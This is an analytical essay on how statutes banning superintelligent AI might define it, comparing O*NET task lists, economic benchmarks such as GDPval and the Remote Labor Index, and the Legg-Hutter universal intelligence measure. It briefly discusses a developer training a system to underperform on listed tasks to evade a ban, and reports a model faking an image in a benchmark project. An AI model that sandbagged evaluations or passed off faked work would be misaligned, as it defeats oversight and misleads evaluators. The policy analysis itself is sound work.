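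Most of the ratings come from workers. According to O*NET, surveyors start with a commercial list of roughly 18 million American workplaces and choose those likely to employ people in the occupations under study. A contact at each workplace names the employees in up to five of those occupations, and the surveyors draw a random sample from the names. Each sampled worker gets one of three questionnaires, and the survey of an occupation is complete when at least 15 usable copies of each questionnaire have come back. All three contain the same questions about tasks, so at least 45 workers will have rated the occupation's tasks. Where workers are rare or hard to reach, the surveyors recruit experts who have done the job, trained people for it or supervised it.

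The workers' answers produce three ratings, which O*NET's *Task Ratings* file gives for 911 occupations. Relevance is the percentage of respondents who say the task is part of their job. Importance is an average on a five-point scale, and frequency runs from yearly or less to hourly or more. A task is "core" if its relevance is at least 67% and its importance at least 3. All other tasks are "supplemental".

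Keeping only the core tasks would shorten the list, but it would remove some of the most demanding work. A difficult operation that only 40% of surgeons in a specialty perform is supplemental, even if they all give it the top score for importance. The cut-off is also inexact. O*NET's five-point scales generally have a margin of error of about half a point. If the task ratings are similarly precise, a task with an average importance of 3.2 could easily have come out as supplemental with a different sample of workers. The program's designers chose that level of precision for school-leavers comparing careers, to whom the error matters little, but a defendant might reasonably object to it.

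### Which tasks are cognitive

The bills refer to "human cognitive performance", but O*NET does not label its tasks as cognitive or otherwise. A drafter would have to add a rule for identifying the cognitive ones, and at least three rules could do this.

O*NET's own ability ratings are the most readily available, and the database separates cognitive abilities from physical ones. According to O*NET, trained analysts produce these ratings after reading what workers reported about their tasks and activities. But the analysts rate whole occupations, so a rule such as "count every job that depends mainly on cognitive abilities" would include all of a job's tasks or none of them. A drafter could identify single tasks by following O*NET's published links from abilities to work activities, and from those to tasks. However, changing a bandage also takes some attention and memory, so the drafter would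 still have to decide how much thinking a task must involve to count.

In 2003, the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane separated mental from manual work, and routine from non-routine work, to explain how computers had changed the demand for labour. Routine work follows explicit rules that a programmer could write down. A drafter could count all mental work, or only the non-routine part, on the grounds that ordinary software already does the routine part.

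The drafter could instead count digital tasks, which a person can do entirely on a computer or telephone. This rule is the easiest to apply to software because software can attempt these tasks without a body.

The table applies these rules to a medical assistant's job, simplified to eight tasks. The first is an O*NET task mentioned in *Labor market impacts*, an analysis by the AI company Anthropic. In this example, the analysts' ratings put the whole job above the drafter's cut-off, and an imaginary system does better than human assistants on the first three tasks and worse on the other five.

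| Task | Whole job, by ability ratings | All mental work | Non-routine mental work | Digital work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorise drug refills and inform pharmacies | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Enter test results in patients' records | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Schedule appointments | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Ask patients about their medical history | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Explain the doctor's instructions | yes | yes | yes | no |
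| Draw blood | yes | no | no | no |
| Change a dressing | yes | no | no | no |
| Sterilise instruments | yes | no | no | no |
| **Tasks counted** | 8 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| **System's coverage share** | 38% | 60% | 33% | 100% |

The same system passes a "most tasks" test if the drafter counts all mental work or all digital work, and fails it otherwise. It passes an "essentially all" test only on digital work. The last two columns each have three tasks, but the only task in both is authorising refills. Even that overlap is doubtful, because a clinic may have a written protocol for refills, and an economist could then call the task routine, leaving the two columns with no tasks in common.

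A statute that cited O*NET would also have to state one of these rules, and someone would have to apply it to 18,838 task statements, because the government has published the list but has not decided which parts of it are cognitive.

### What exposure studies measure

Since 2023, when Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues wrote *GPTs are GPTs*, researchers have used O*NET's tasks as the denominator when estimating how much work AI could affect. Eloundou's team estimated whether a large language model (LLM) could let a person finish each task at least twice as fast. A task scores 1 if the model alone would be enough, 0.5 if it would also take extra software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's theoretical exposure is the average score of its tasks.

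Anthropic has since added data on what people do with its models. For the first edition of its Economic Index, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues matched more than four million conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks, and found that software development and writing accounted for nearly half of all use. In March 2026 the company combined this kind of data with the earlier scores in a measure that it calls observed exposure. A task counts as covered if Eloundou and her colleagues rated it feasible and people use Claude for it often enough at work. In simplified form, an occupation's observed exposure is

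$$E = \sum_i s_i\, a_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the share of working time that goes to task $i$. The value of $a_i$ is 1 if people hand the whole task to Claude, ½ if they use Claude to help them do it, and 0 if the task is not covered. Suppose medical assistants spend a tenth of their time on appointments, which Claude handles alone, and a fifth on records, which they update with its help. If Claude does nothing else for them, their observed exposure is 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × ½, or 0.2.

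Anthropic reports a theoretical exposure of 94% for computing and mathematical jobs, but an observed exposure of 33%. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%. About 30% of American workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, have jobs with zero observed exposure.

The formula for $E$ looks like the one for the coverage share, with working time as the weight, but neither kind of exposure measures whether a system reaches human level. Theoretical exposure depends on whether a system speeds up a task. A dictation program might halve the time a doctor takes to write up notes, though it could not write the notes itself. Conversely, a system that diagnosed skin cancer better than any doctor might not shorten the appointment. Anthropic nevertheless labels theoretical exposure in its chart as the share of tasks that LLMs "could theoretically perform".

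That label could mislead a court. Euronews' *How AI will reshape work* (2026) repeated the figures as "theoretical capability", with 91.3% for management, 89% for legal work and 77% for the life and social sciences. Including computing, the figures exceed 50% in at least 11 of the 22 broad groups into which statisticians sort civilian jobs. A prosecutor who took "most domains" to mean most of these groups could claim that AI had already met or exceeded the legal threshold. But the figures reflect LLMs from early 2023, when the best scored only 27 out of 100 on Hendrycks and colleagues' test.

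Observed exposure has a different defect. People may not use a system for everything it can do. Eloundou and her colleagues gave the drug refill task a score of 1, but Anthropic has never observed Claude doing it. Anthropic suggests general reasons for such gaps, including legal constraints, the need for particular software and the time people take to check results. None of these would make a system less capable of the task, and a ban based on use would let a company keep a very powerful system outside the definition by not selling it. People also use Claude for tasks with a score of 0, which made up about 3% of the use that Anthropic matched to tasks. Either the models failed at these tasks or the ratings are out of date, and data on use alone can't show which.

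Both measures suit the purpose economists developed them for. For example, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) uses Anthropic's data to look for effects on wages and employment in 321 occupations. An employer may cut jobs because AI makes the remaining staff faster, even if the AI doesn't outperform anyone.

Anthropic has also surveyed workers directly. For its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), about 9,700 Claude users estimated what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. Their estimates tended to fall between the observed and theoretical figures for their occupations. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. This question is closer to the legal one because it concerns AI working without a person, but the respondents were not typical workers. About 30% had computing or mathematical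 jobs, compared with 4% of all American employees. People with at least 15 years' experience put the share about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year. They may know about difficult parts of the job that beginners have not met yet, or they may underestimate AI because it competes with them.

Even an accurate answer to that survey would not show that AI does the tasks as well as people, because a system can complete a task and still do it worse than an ordinary employee would. The same is true of the estimates of how successful Claude is in its conversations, which Anthropic added in an earlier edition described on its *Economic Research* page. Testing whether AI matches people requires giving both the same work and comparing the results. OpenAI's GDPval test does this for a selection of paid tasks, but none of the exposure studies does.

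O*NET would be of limited help to anyone who tried. Its ratings show how often workers do a task and how much it matters to the job, but not how well they do it, so the list provides no standard of human performance. The task statements are also too general to use as test questions. "Represent clients in court" could mean contesting a parking fine or defending someone against a murder charge. An evaluator would have to write specific cases for every task, decide how to mark them and recruit workers for comparison. With only ten workers per task, the whole list would require 188,380 human attempts. In practice, evaluators would test a sample, and the developer and the government would each have reasons to prefer a different one.

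### Work that employers do not report

O*NET's surveyors reach most workers through their employers, so the database has little information about unpaid tasks such as raising one's own children, caring for a parent with dementia or deciding whether to take out a mortgage. It still covers much unpaid work indirectly, through paid jobs that involve similar tasks. Nursery staff look after children, for example, and accountants fill in other people's tax returns. The work it misses mostly depends on a long personal relationship, such as knowing when a teenage son is lying.

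People often use AI for unpaid work. According to Anthropic, personal use makes up around 35% of conversations on its chat and Cowork products on weekdays and just under half at weekends. More than 80% of the conversations that produce recipes, personal guidance or creative writing are personal. Some of these conversations would match a task in a dietician's or novelist's job, but observed exposure excludes them because they aren't for work.

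Time-use surveys could fill part of this gap. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has run the American Time Use Survey since 2003. People aged 15 and over describe what they did the previous day, and coders sort the answers into several hundred activities, including housework, childcare, volunteering and managing household finances. A drafter could add these activities to O*NET's tasks and use the reported hours as weights.

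However, the result would be a poor list of tasks. The survey measures how long people spend on an activity, not what they have to achieve, so an hour of playing with a toddler and an hour of teaching her to read may differ in the data only by activity code. Many of the activities, such as sleeping and watching television, are not things a machine could do better than a person in any useful sense. Interviewers also record only one main activity at a time, with childcare as the chief exception. If someone plans a difficult conversation with her sister while washing up, the data will show only the washing up. People do a lot of unpaid thinking during other activities, so omitting it is a serious loss for a definition based on cognitive tasks.

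Time-use surveys would help even less with crime. Few people would tell a government interviewer that they had spent the afternoon committing fraud, and business directories do not list ransomware gangs. Some crimes, too, have lawful counterparts. O*NET has an entry for penetration testers, who break into computer systems with the owner's permission, and a system that outperformed them would probably also be good at breaking in without permission. But no lawful job includes choosing a hospital to extort, laundering the ransom and avoiding arrest for a year, and success at the separate steps would not prove that a system could carry out the whole crime.

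Military strategy is missing for a different reason. O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* records an earlier release with task statements for only 923 of its 1,016 occupation titles, and the specifically military occupations are among those without. The time-use survey also leaves out people on active duty. Political strategy appears at most in pieces, such as the work of press officers and pollsters.

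O*NET's list includes AI research, mainly under computer and information research scientists, but it hardly affects a system's coverage share. If that occupation has the average number of tasks and every task has equal weight, automating the whole occupation would raise the share by about 0.1 percentage points. The Ban Act's drafters, by contrast, singled out the automation of AI research.

O*NET does not list research that nobody is yet employed to do. A laboratory staffed by thousands of copies of one AI system, for instance, would need methods of dividing and checking work that no human research director has used. O*NET's staff do add emerging tasks. In release 29.3, according to O*NET, a new method combining AI with human experts identified drone-related tasks for 55 occupations. Those tasks had already begun to change people's jobs, whereas a ban on developing superintelligence is meant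 to apply before the systems exist.

Work found only outside the United States is a smaller problem for an American statute. In India and Mexico, for example, professional letter-writers draft petitions and love letters for clients who cannot write their own. American courts could ignore such work, but the parties to an international agreement would have to choose one national list or merge several. Canada has its own, Employment and Social Development Canada's *Occupational and Skills Information System (OaSIS)* (2025).

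A legislature could add the missing tasks by hand, perhaps by writing a dozen new statements about extortion, military planning and bringing down a government, which are close to the dangers that the Ban Act's sponsors describe. If every statement counted equally, those twelve would make up less than 0.1% of the enlarged list. A system that could do all twelve would still fall well short of "most tasks" if it could do only a third of ordinary jobs. A system that did 60% of office and factory work better than people would be illegal, even if it was useless at all twelve.

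## The economic view: weight tasks by what they are worth

On the economic view, a definition should weight each task by its worth, and the best evidence of that is what people pay for it. Counting job tasks equally produces odd results, even if the list leaves out extortion and war. If nursing and a trade with 300 workers each have 20 tasks in O*NET, they count the same, although the United States has more than three million registered nurses.

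Pay has advantages as a source of weights. The government already publishes what people earn in some 830 occupations. These figures reflect how millions of employers and customers spend their own money, so a drafter would not need a panel to decide whether reading X-rays matters more than folding napkins. Trivial tasks would carry little weight, so adding a hundred of them would hardly change whether a system counts as superintelligent.

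Relabelling tasks would not change the result either. The imaginary system that beat people at six out of ten tasks lost its majority when a drafter merged arithmetic with theorem proving and dropped chess. With pay weights, the merged task would carry the combined pay of the two it replaced, and dropping chess would make little difference because few people earn a living from it.

### "Most economically valuable work"

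OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) described this as a plan to make machines smarter than people. The two differ because a system could outperform people at most paid work and still be worse than them at making friends or raising a child.

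The charter gives a level ("outperform"), a breadth ("most") and a task set ("economically valuable work"), which is more than the bills do. But it doesn't specify whether "most" means most jobs, most working hours or most of the money. It also covers physical work such as bricklaying, so a system without a robot body might fail the test however well it reasoned. A company can leave such questions open in a mission statement. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles published in 2026 by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, focus less on a future AGI and more on the present.

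### From GDP to 220 public tasks

OpenAI researchers later built a test of economically valuable work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, chose and graded the tasks in five steps:

1. They kept the sectors that contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). There were nine.
2. They assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in it, and ranked the occupations in each sector by total wages.
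3. They removed occupations that were not "predominantly digital". An OpenAI model, GPT-4o, labelled each of an occupation's O*NET tasks as digital or not. An occupation passed if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, after weighting by relevance, importance and frequency. Taking the top five in each sector produced 44 occupations (one sector must have only four), which together earn about $3 trillion a year.
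4. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work. The full set has 1,320 tasks, or 30 per occupation. OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation.
5. For the public tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked the AI's work against a professional's without being told which was which.

Typical tasks include preparing a price quote for medical equipment and writing up an insurance investigation. The experts took about seven hours per task on average. The grading was not perfectly blind, because some models had a recognisable style and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

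The first two steps exclude some work regardless of what it pays. Agriculture makes up only about 1% of American GDP, so no farming job could be included through its own sector. The $3 trillion also overstates how much work the test covers, because it counts everything that people in the 44 occupations earn, including their pay for tasks the test leaves out: physical work, talking to colleagues and using specialist software.

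GDPval uses economic data to choose its tasks but not to weight them in the final score. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated a dollar value for each task by multiplying the time it takes by the occupation's median hourly wage. In the public set, the values range from $12.59 to $4,114.20. But the headline result is the share of comparisons in which the AI's work was at least as good as the professional's, so a $12.59 task counts as much as one worth over 300 times more.

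In the first results, from 2025, the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which won or tied 47.6% of the time. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that by February 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties, while GPT-5.2 on its highest effort setting won 50% and tied 21%. If a court used GDPval to apply the phrase "match or exceed" in S. 2938, both models would pass on most tasks. If it applied "exceeds", the word in Sanders and Casar's later description, GPT-5.2 would fall just short of most tasks because it won only half the time.

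Many later comparisons use a different grader. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of GDPval and was using it on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September. According to Brand and Burnham's February description, an AI judge compares the models' work on the public tasks and turns the results into Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 led the Artificial Analysis ranking with 1,890 points. Because the comparison includes no human work, these scores can show that one model does better than another, but not that either does better than a human professional.

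### Projects that clients paid for

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses individual sales instead of national statistics. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and paid them an average of $41 for samples of past work. After adding a few projects from elsewhere and removing unsuitable ones, they had 240 projects, including animated advertisements, floor plans, jewellery designs and musical arrangements. Each consists of a client's brief, the files needed to do the job and the professional's finished work. The projects took people an average of 28.9 hours and cost an average of $632.60, although the median price was $200.

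Three evaluators decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In the first results, the best system, an agent called Manus, reached 2.5%, or six projects. GPT-5 completed four.

The rate has since risen quickly. In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The same three models were at the top of the project's leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, in July, before the release of GPT-6 Astra. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave a provisional figure of 16.1% for Fable 5, based on 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government had restricted access to the model before evaluators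 could finish.

Part of the increase may come from better testing conditions. The first tests had a one-hour time limit. According to the Center for AI Safety, each system now has up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent criticises the work until it approves the result or the budget runs out.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and an evaluator could discover this only by opening the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show. This suggests that an AI judge is adequate for ranking models but not for applying a legal threshold, which depends on the absolute score.

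### Why the two tests disagree

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | professionals wrote them for the test | freelancers had sold most of them to clients |
| Typical output | documents, spreadsheets, slides | videos, designs, 3D models, music |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| A task counts as a success if | an expert ranks the AI's work level with the human's or above it | a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good |
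| Best score in the first results | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best score by February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

The gap appears even when the same model is tested on both. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval and an automation rate of 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. Under a "most tasks" definition, GPT-5.2 Pro would have been well over the threshold on GDPval in February 2026, while no model was close to it on the Remote Labor Index.

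The type of output probably explains much of the difference. Brand and Burnham describe GDPval as mostly research and writing, whereas the Remote Labor Index favours multimedia because evaluators must be able to inspect the finished work on a screen. Language models have been better at writing a report than at checking whether a house looks the same from two angles. Many failures on the index were inconsistencies of this kind. Others included missing files and an eight-second video that should have lasted eight minutes.

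Task length is a weaker explanation. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and worse as tasks got longer. But the Center for AI Safety found that the newer models succeeded about as often on the index's long projects as on its short ones. They took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

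Differences in testing conditions don't explain much either, at least for the results in the table. Brand and Burnham note that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the index's developers extended the time limit and installed more software.

Mazeika and colleagues also excluded content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of these projects, so including them would provide little information. This makes sense for a test meant to track progress, since a question that every model answers correctly doesn't help compare them. But it is a serious problem for a legal definition, because the coverage share has to include the tasks on which a system succeeds. Fable 5 completed 38 of the 240 projects, or 15.8%. If the researchers had added 240 writing projects and Fable 5 had completed them all, its rate would have met the threshold of "most", at 278 out of 480, or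 58%.

Both tests have a sound economic basis, so a statute that referred only to "economically valuable work" would not specify which to use. Brand and Burnham think a full score on either test would show that workers could delegate many tasks, not that AI could replace them. Both tests give clear instructions and omit the back-and-forth with colleagues and clients that takes up much of a working day.

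### Hours, wages, prices or GDP

After choosing the tasks, a drafter still has to decide what "worth" means. In the invented town below, an AI system outperforms people at bookkeeping and booking holidays but not at home care or letting flats. Value added, which adds up to GDP, is what customers pay a business minus what the business spends on goods and services from others.

| Weekly totals | Hours worked | Wages | Customers pay | Value added |
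|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home care | 550 | $11,000 | $14,000 | $13,000 |
| Letting flats | 50 | $2,000 | $20,000 | $18,000 |
| Bookkeeping | 200 | $10,000 | $12,000 | $11,000 |
| Booking holidays | 200 | $6,000 | $54,000 | $8,000 |
| **System's coverage share** | 40% | 55% | 66% | 38% |

The system passes a "most" test if tasks are weighted by wages or prices, but fails if they are weighted by hours or value added. Home care takes more than half the hours, but it pays badly. Holidays are expensive mainly because the price includes flights and hotels, which the travel agent does not provide. Letting flats takes little work but brings the owners a lot of rent.

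Rent has a similar effect in the real economy. American statisticians include in GDP the rent that homeowners would pay if they rented their own homes, although it isn't payment for anyone's work. This raises real estate's share of GDP, and real estate is one of GDPval's nine sectors. GDPval also switches between measures, using GDP to choose sectors, wages to choose occupations, O*NET's ratings to identify digital work and a simple count for the final score.

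Weighting projects by price changes a ranking on the Remote Labor Index. In the first results, Grok 4 completed five projects and GPT-5 completed four, but GPT-5's projects had cost clients $1,180 in total and Grok 4's had cost $858, so GPT-5 ranks higher by price. Weighting by price also gives a few large projects a lot of influence. A single $10,000 project counts as much as 50 projects at the median price of $200 and makes up about 7% of the total value.

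A drafter who used market weights would also have to choose a year, because the number of contracts for a task and the price of each can change in opposite directions. Upwork (2026) reported that freelancers started 90% more contracts for generative AI and creative production than a year earlier, while earnings per contract fell by 13%, so total earnings in this category grew by only about 65%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study conducted with Upwork, also finds that demand for freelance services is shifting and that AI-related projects have larger budgets.

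### What pay does not measure

The bills refer to "cognitive performance", but pay is a poor guide to how much thinking a task requires. Employers also pay for danger, unsocial hours, scarce licences and a willingness to live in remote places such as oil rigs. A lawyer in Manhattan can charge several times what a small-town lawyer charges for the same contract. Proving a theorem in pure mathematics may be harder than drafting that contract, but there may be no buyer for the proof.

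Pay does not measure importance to society very well either. Water is cheaper than diamonds although people need it more, because a price reflects the value of one more unit, not of the whole supply. Childcare workers earn little, but many other jobs would stop without them. Wages also do not reflect the harm that mistakes can cause. When experts reviewed the GDPval tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a professional, they rated about 3% of the failures catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong if someone used the work. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their cost estimates leave out the damage from such errors.

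A defender could reply that economic tasks are still a good test of general ability if the list is broad enough. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI that could automate all current remote work, without having been trained narrowly for the test, would probably have many of the general cognitive skills that people use to learn new jobs. That is plausible, but much less so for a system that can do only 51% of remote work, which is all that "most" requires, because it might be excellent at documents and hopeless at everything else.

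The abilities that most worry the bills' sponsors may have no market price. There are no published wages for engineering a pandemic or overthrowing a government. Criminals pay one another for stolen passwords and ransomware, but American GDP excludes illegal production, and the prices would be misleading even if it were included. A gang that shuts down a hospital's computers might earn $50,000 because that is what the hospital can afford, regardless of how many patients die.

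AI research is paid work, but weighting tasks by pay would make it count for even less than the roughly 0.1% it gets when all O*NET tasks count equally. About 40,000 Americans work as computer and information research scientists, at a typical salary of around $140,000. Together they earn less than $6 billion, or about 0.06% of the more than $10 trillion that all American workers earn. This estimate is rough because many people who build AI systems have other job titles, such as software developer. But even if the share were ten times as large, the one kind of work that the Ban Act's drafters singled out would count for less than 1%.

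### Job loss as a harm

Supporters of the economic view can answer part of this criticism well. Besides pandemics and coups, supporters of a ban worry about human economic obsolescence, which the Future of Life Institute's petition lists among its concerns. If one purpose of the law is to stop machines from replacing human labour, then paid work is what the law is meant to protect, as well as a stand-in for intelligence. The task test also would not need to capture every dangerous ability, because the "or" clause in the Sanders and Casar bill covers systems that could disempower humanity.

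This reply supports some economic weights better than others. Wage weights would count a surgeon's work several times as much as a cleaner's, although both would be equally unemployed if they lost their jobs. GDP weights would also count the landlord's rent. For a law meant to protect livelihoods, it would be better to weight each kind of work by the number of people who depend on it, or the hours they spend on it, than by its monetary value. In the invented town, that would mean using the first column, where the system falls short of "most".

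A system can also replace people without outperforming them. When experts preferred a professional's work to GPT-5's on GDPval, they most often described GPT-5's as acceptable but worse. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated that GPT-5's work was 474 times cheaper than a person's if nobody checked it, but only 1.18 times cheaper if an expert reviewed each result and redid the failures. An employer who checks everything therefore has little reason to dismiss anyone, but one who accepts mediocre work could dismiss a whole department. A definition that requires AI to match or exceed human performance would not cover a system that replaced people in this way, whichever economic weights the drafter chose.

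## The open-ended view: define a space of possible tasks

A list of paid jobs from 1935 would not have included building an atomic bomb, although physicists built one ten years later. The most important abilities of a superintelligence may likewise be ones nobody has thought to list, so even a complete record of what people do today could omit the abilities that are the reason for banning it. On the open-ended view, a definition should therefore give a rule that covers every possible task of a given kind, such as every task that a computer could set and mark.

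A closed list is also easy to get around. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates this with random sequences. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a fixed set of statistical tests, someone could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them all. Under a ban, a developer would instead want to fail the tests, and could train a system to do badly at enough of the listed tasks to stay below the cut-off while keeping every ability that the list leaves out.

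An open-ended definition can also extend past human level, where the psychologists' 100-point score stops, and cover abilities that people don't have. Legg and Hutter, for example, measure what an agent achieves, whatever mix of capacities it uses.

### A sum over every computable environment

Legg and Hutter start from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program or a person pressing buttons. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing. Almost any game, exam or problem can take this form. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins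 are biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

They combine an agent's results in all such environments into one score:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence.
- $E$ is the task set. It contains every environment that a computer program could describe, provided that the total reward on offer is never more than 1.
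- $\mu$ is one of these environments.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short program can print them. The length also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the program.
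- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it.

The formula resembles the one for the coverage share, except that the agent gets partial credit on each task and the weights may sum to less than 1.

The invented example below has only three environments and two agents. In the first environment, the agent earns reward by pressing "up". In the second, which Legg and Hutter also use, it earns reward by choosing a different action from last time. The third is chess. One agent is a simple program that learns which actions earn reward, and the other plays perfect chess and can do nothing else.

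| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Simple learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press "up" | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Alternate | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Chess | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0 | 1 |
| **Score** | | | **0.275** | **0.016** |

The learner scores 0.8 × 1/4 + 0.6 × 1/8 = 0.275, and the chess program scores 1 × 1/64, or about 0.016. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, below a very basic learning program, because Deep Blue would fail at even trivial tasks other than chess.

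Legg and Hutter could not give all environments the same weight, because there are infinitely many and the total would be infinite. They give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would count as a wrong answer on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward agents, on average, for preferring simple explanations.

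*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the weights. Using it in a legal definition faces the further objection that, even if simple explanations are more likely to be true, this gives a legislature no reason to care more about simple tasks.

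A task that takes a 1,000-bit program to describe has a weight of about 1 in 10^301. The full rules of chess would probably need thousands of bits, and designing a vaccine or running a hospital would take far more than 1,000. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) presents this as a bias towards simple environments, and claims that those with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score. That may be too strong, since complex environments are so numerous that their tiny weights could add up. But any particular task that worries the bills' sponsors would still have a negligible weight.

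Nobody knows how people would score either. Legg and Hutter suspect that humans might not do much better than some machine-learning programs in complex environments, because much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory input. If a law used this measure to decide which systems "match or exceed" people, it would ban even a fairly simple program that scored higher than they did.

A court also could not calculate the score. No general method can find the shortest program for every environment, so $K$ is not computable, and any real test can use only a finite sample. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) develops such a test, using short random programs in a very simple programming language as environments. The test can compare learning programs, but its environments are not much like the work of a lawyer or a general.

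### Tasks that interest people

Legg and Hutter are also among the 14 co-authors of *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report about what might follow human-level AI. The report describes its use of the Legg-Hutter score as "not literal". It uses the score to ground the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum, with AGI some way along it and superintelligence much further. At the far end is AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which gets the highest possible score. AIXI considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because it depends on $K$.

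Genewein and colleagues need only a rough position on this continuum, so they do not set a threshold score for superintelligence. They define it informally as a system with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity. For readers who find "all computable tasks" too broad, they suggest limiting the space to tasks of "current and future human interest". A drafter could give all other tasks a low weight or exclude them, though excluding them would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees about AIXI.

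That limit would remove most of the random programs, but it would bring back much of the vagueness of "cognitive tasks". Witnesses can tell a judge what interests people now, but not what will interest them in 2040, because interests change. In 1935, for example, few people outside physics were interested in splitting atoms.

*Levels of AGI* (2024), an earlier DeepMind paper by Morris and colleagues, recommends choosing tasks that people value, and it counts social and artistic value as well as economic value. A ban that used the word "value" could cover different abilities from one that used "interest". The public has a strong interest in whether a system can design a pandemic virus, but hardly anyone values the task itself. "Interest" would be the better word for a drafter who wanted to include dangerous abilities.

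Genewein and colleagues also set a much higher bar than the bills do. The top level in *Levels of AGI* requires a system to outperform individual experts, but Genewein and colleagues require it to outperform large, well-coordinated groups of them. Their example is a group of tens of thousands of experts working on a single problem for ten years, with the technology and knowledge available in 2010. The system would have to do better in a tenth of that time or less. They fix the technology at a past date because people with unlimited time and tools could build a superintelligence and use it to solve the problem.

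With 20,000 experts, this comes to 200,000 years of work per problem, so no evaluator could run the comparison. An evaluator might instead compare the system with what a whole research field achieved between 2010 and 2020. But the field's results would probably be in the system's training data, and removing every trace of them would be hard.

The high bar also excludes systems that the bills might cover. Genewein and colleagues place a system that matches human experts across a broad range of tasks, but does not exceed them, between AGI and superintelligence. Such a system would pass the task test in S. 2938, which only requires a system to match humans.

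Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a method of learning, so it is fairer to compare it with the method used to train a language model than with the finished model. The bills, however, are about finished systems. A company with an excellent training method may have used it so far only to build a modest model, which a judge would have no reason to call superintelligent.

### If every task counts equally, everybody ties

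Counting every possible task equally gives a useless result, though a drafter might try it to avoid arguments about weights. A small example shows this for a finite number of tasks, where equal counting is at least possible.

Suppose each task is a sequence of three binary digits, and the system sees the first two and has to predict the third. There are eight possible sequences, from 000 to 111. If the system sees 00 and predicts 0, it will be right about 000 and wrong about 001. If it predicts 1, the reverse is true. Either way it gets one of the two right, and the same holds after 01, 10 and 11. Every method of prediction therefore gets exactly four of the eight right, so a superintelligence would do no better than a schoolchild.

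This is a simple case of the "no free lunch" theorem. David Wolpert and William Macready published a well-known version in 1997 for programs that search for the best solution to a problem. In the version for learning, all methods make the same average number of errors on new cases if every possible pattern counts equally, so a method that does better than guessing on some patterns must do worse on others.

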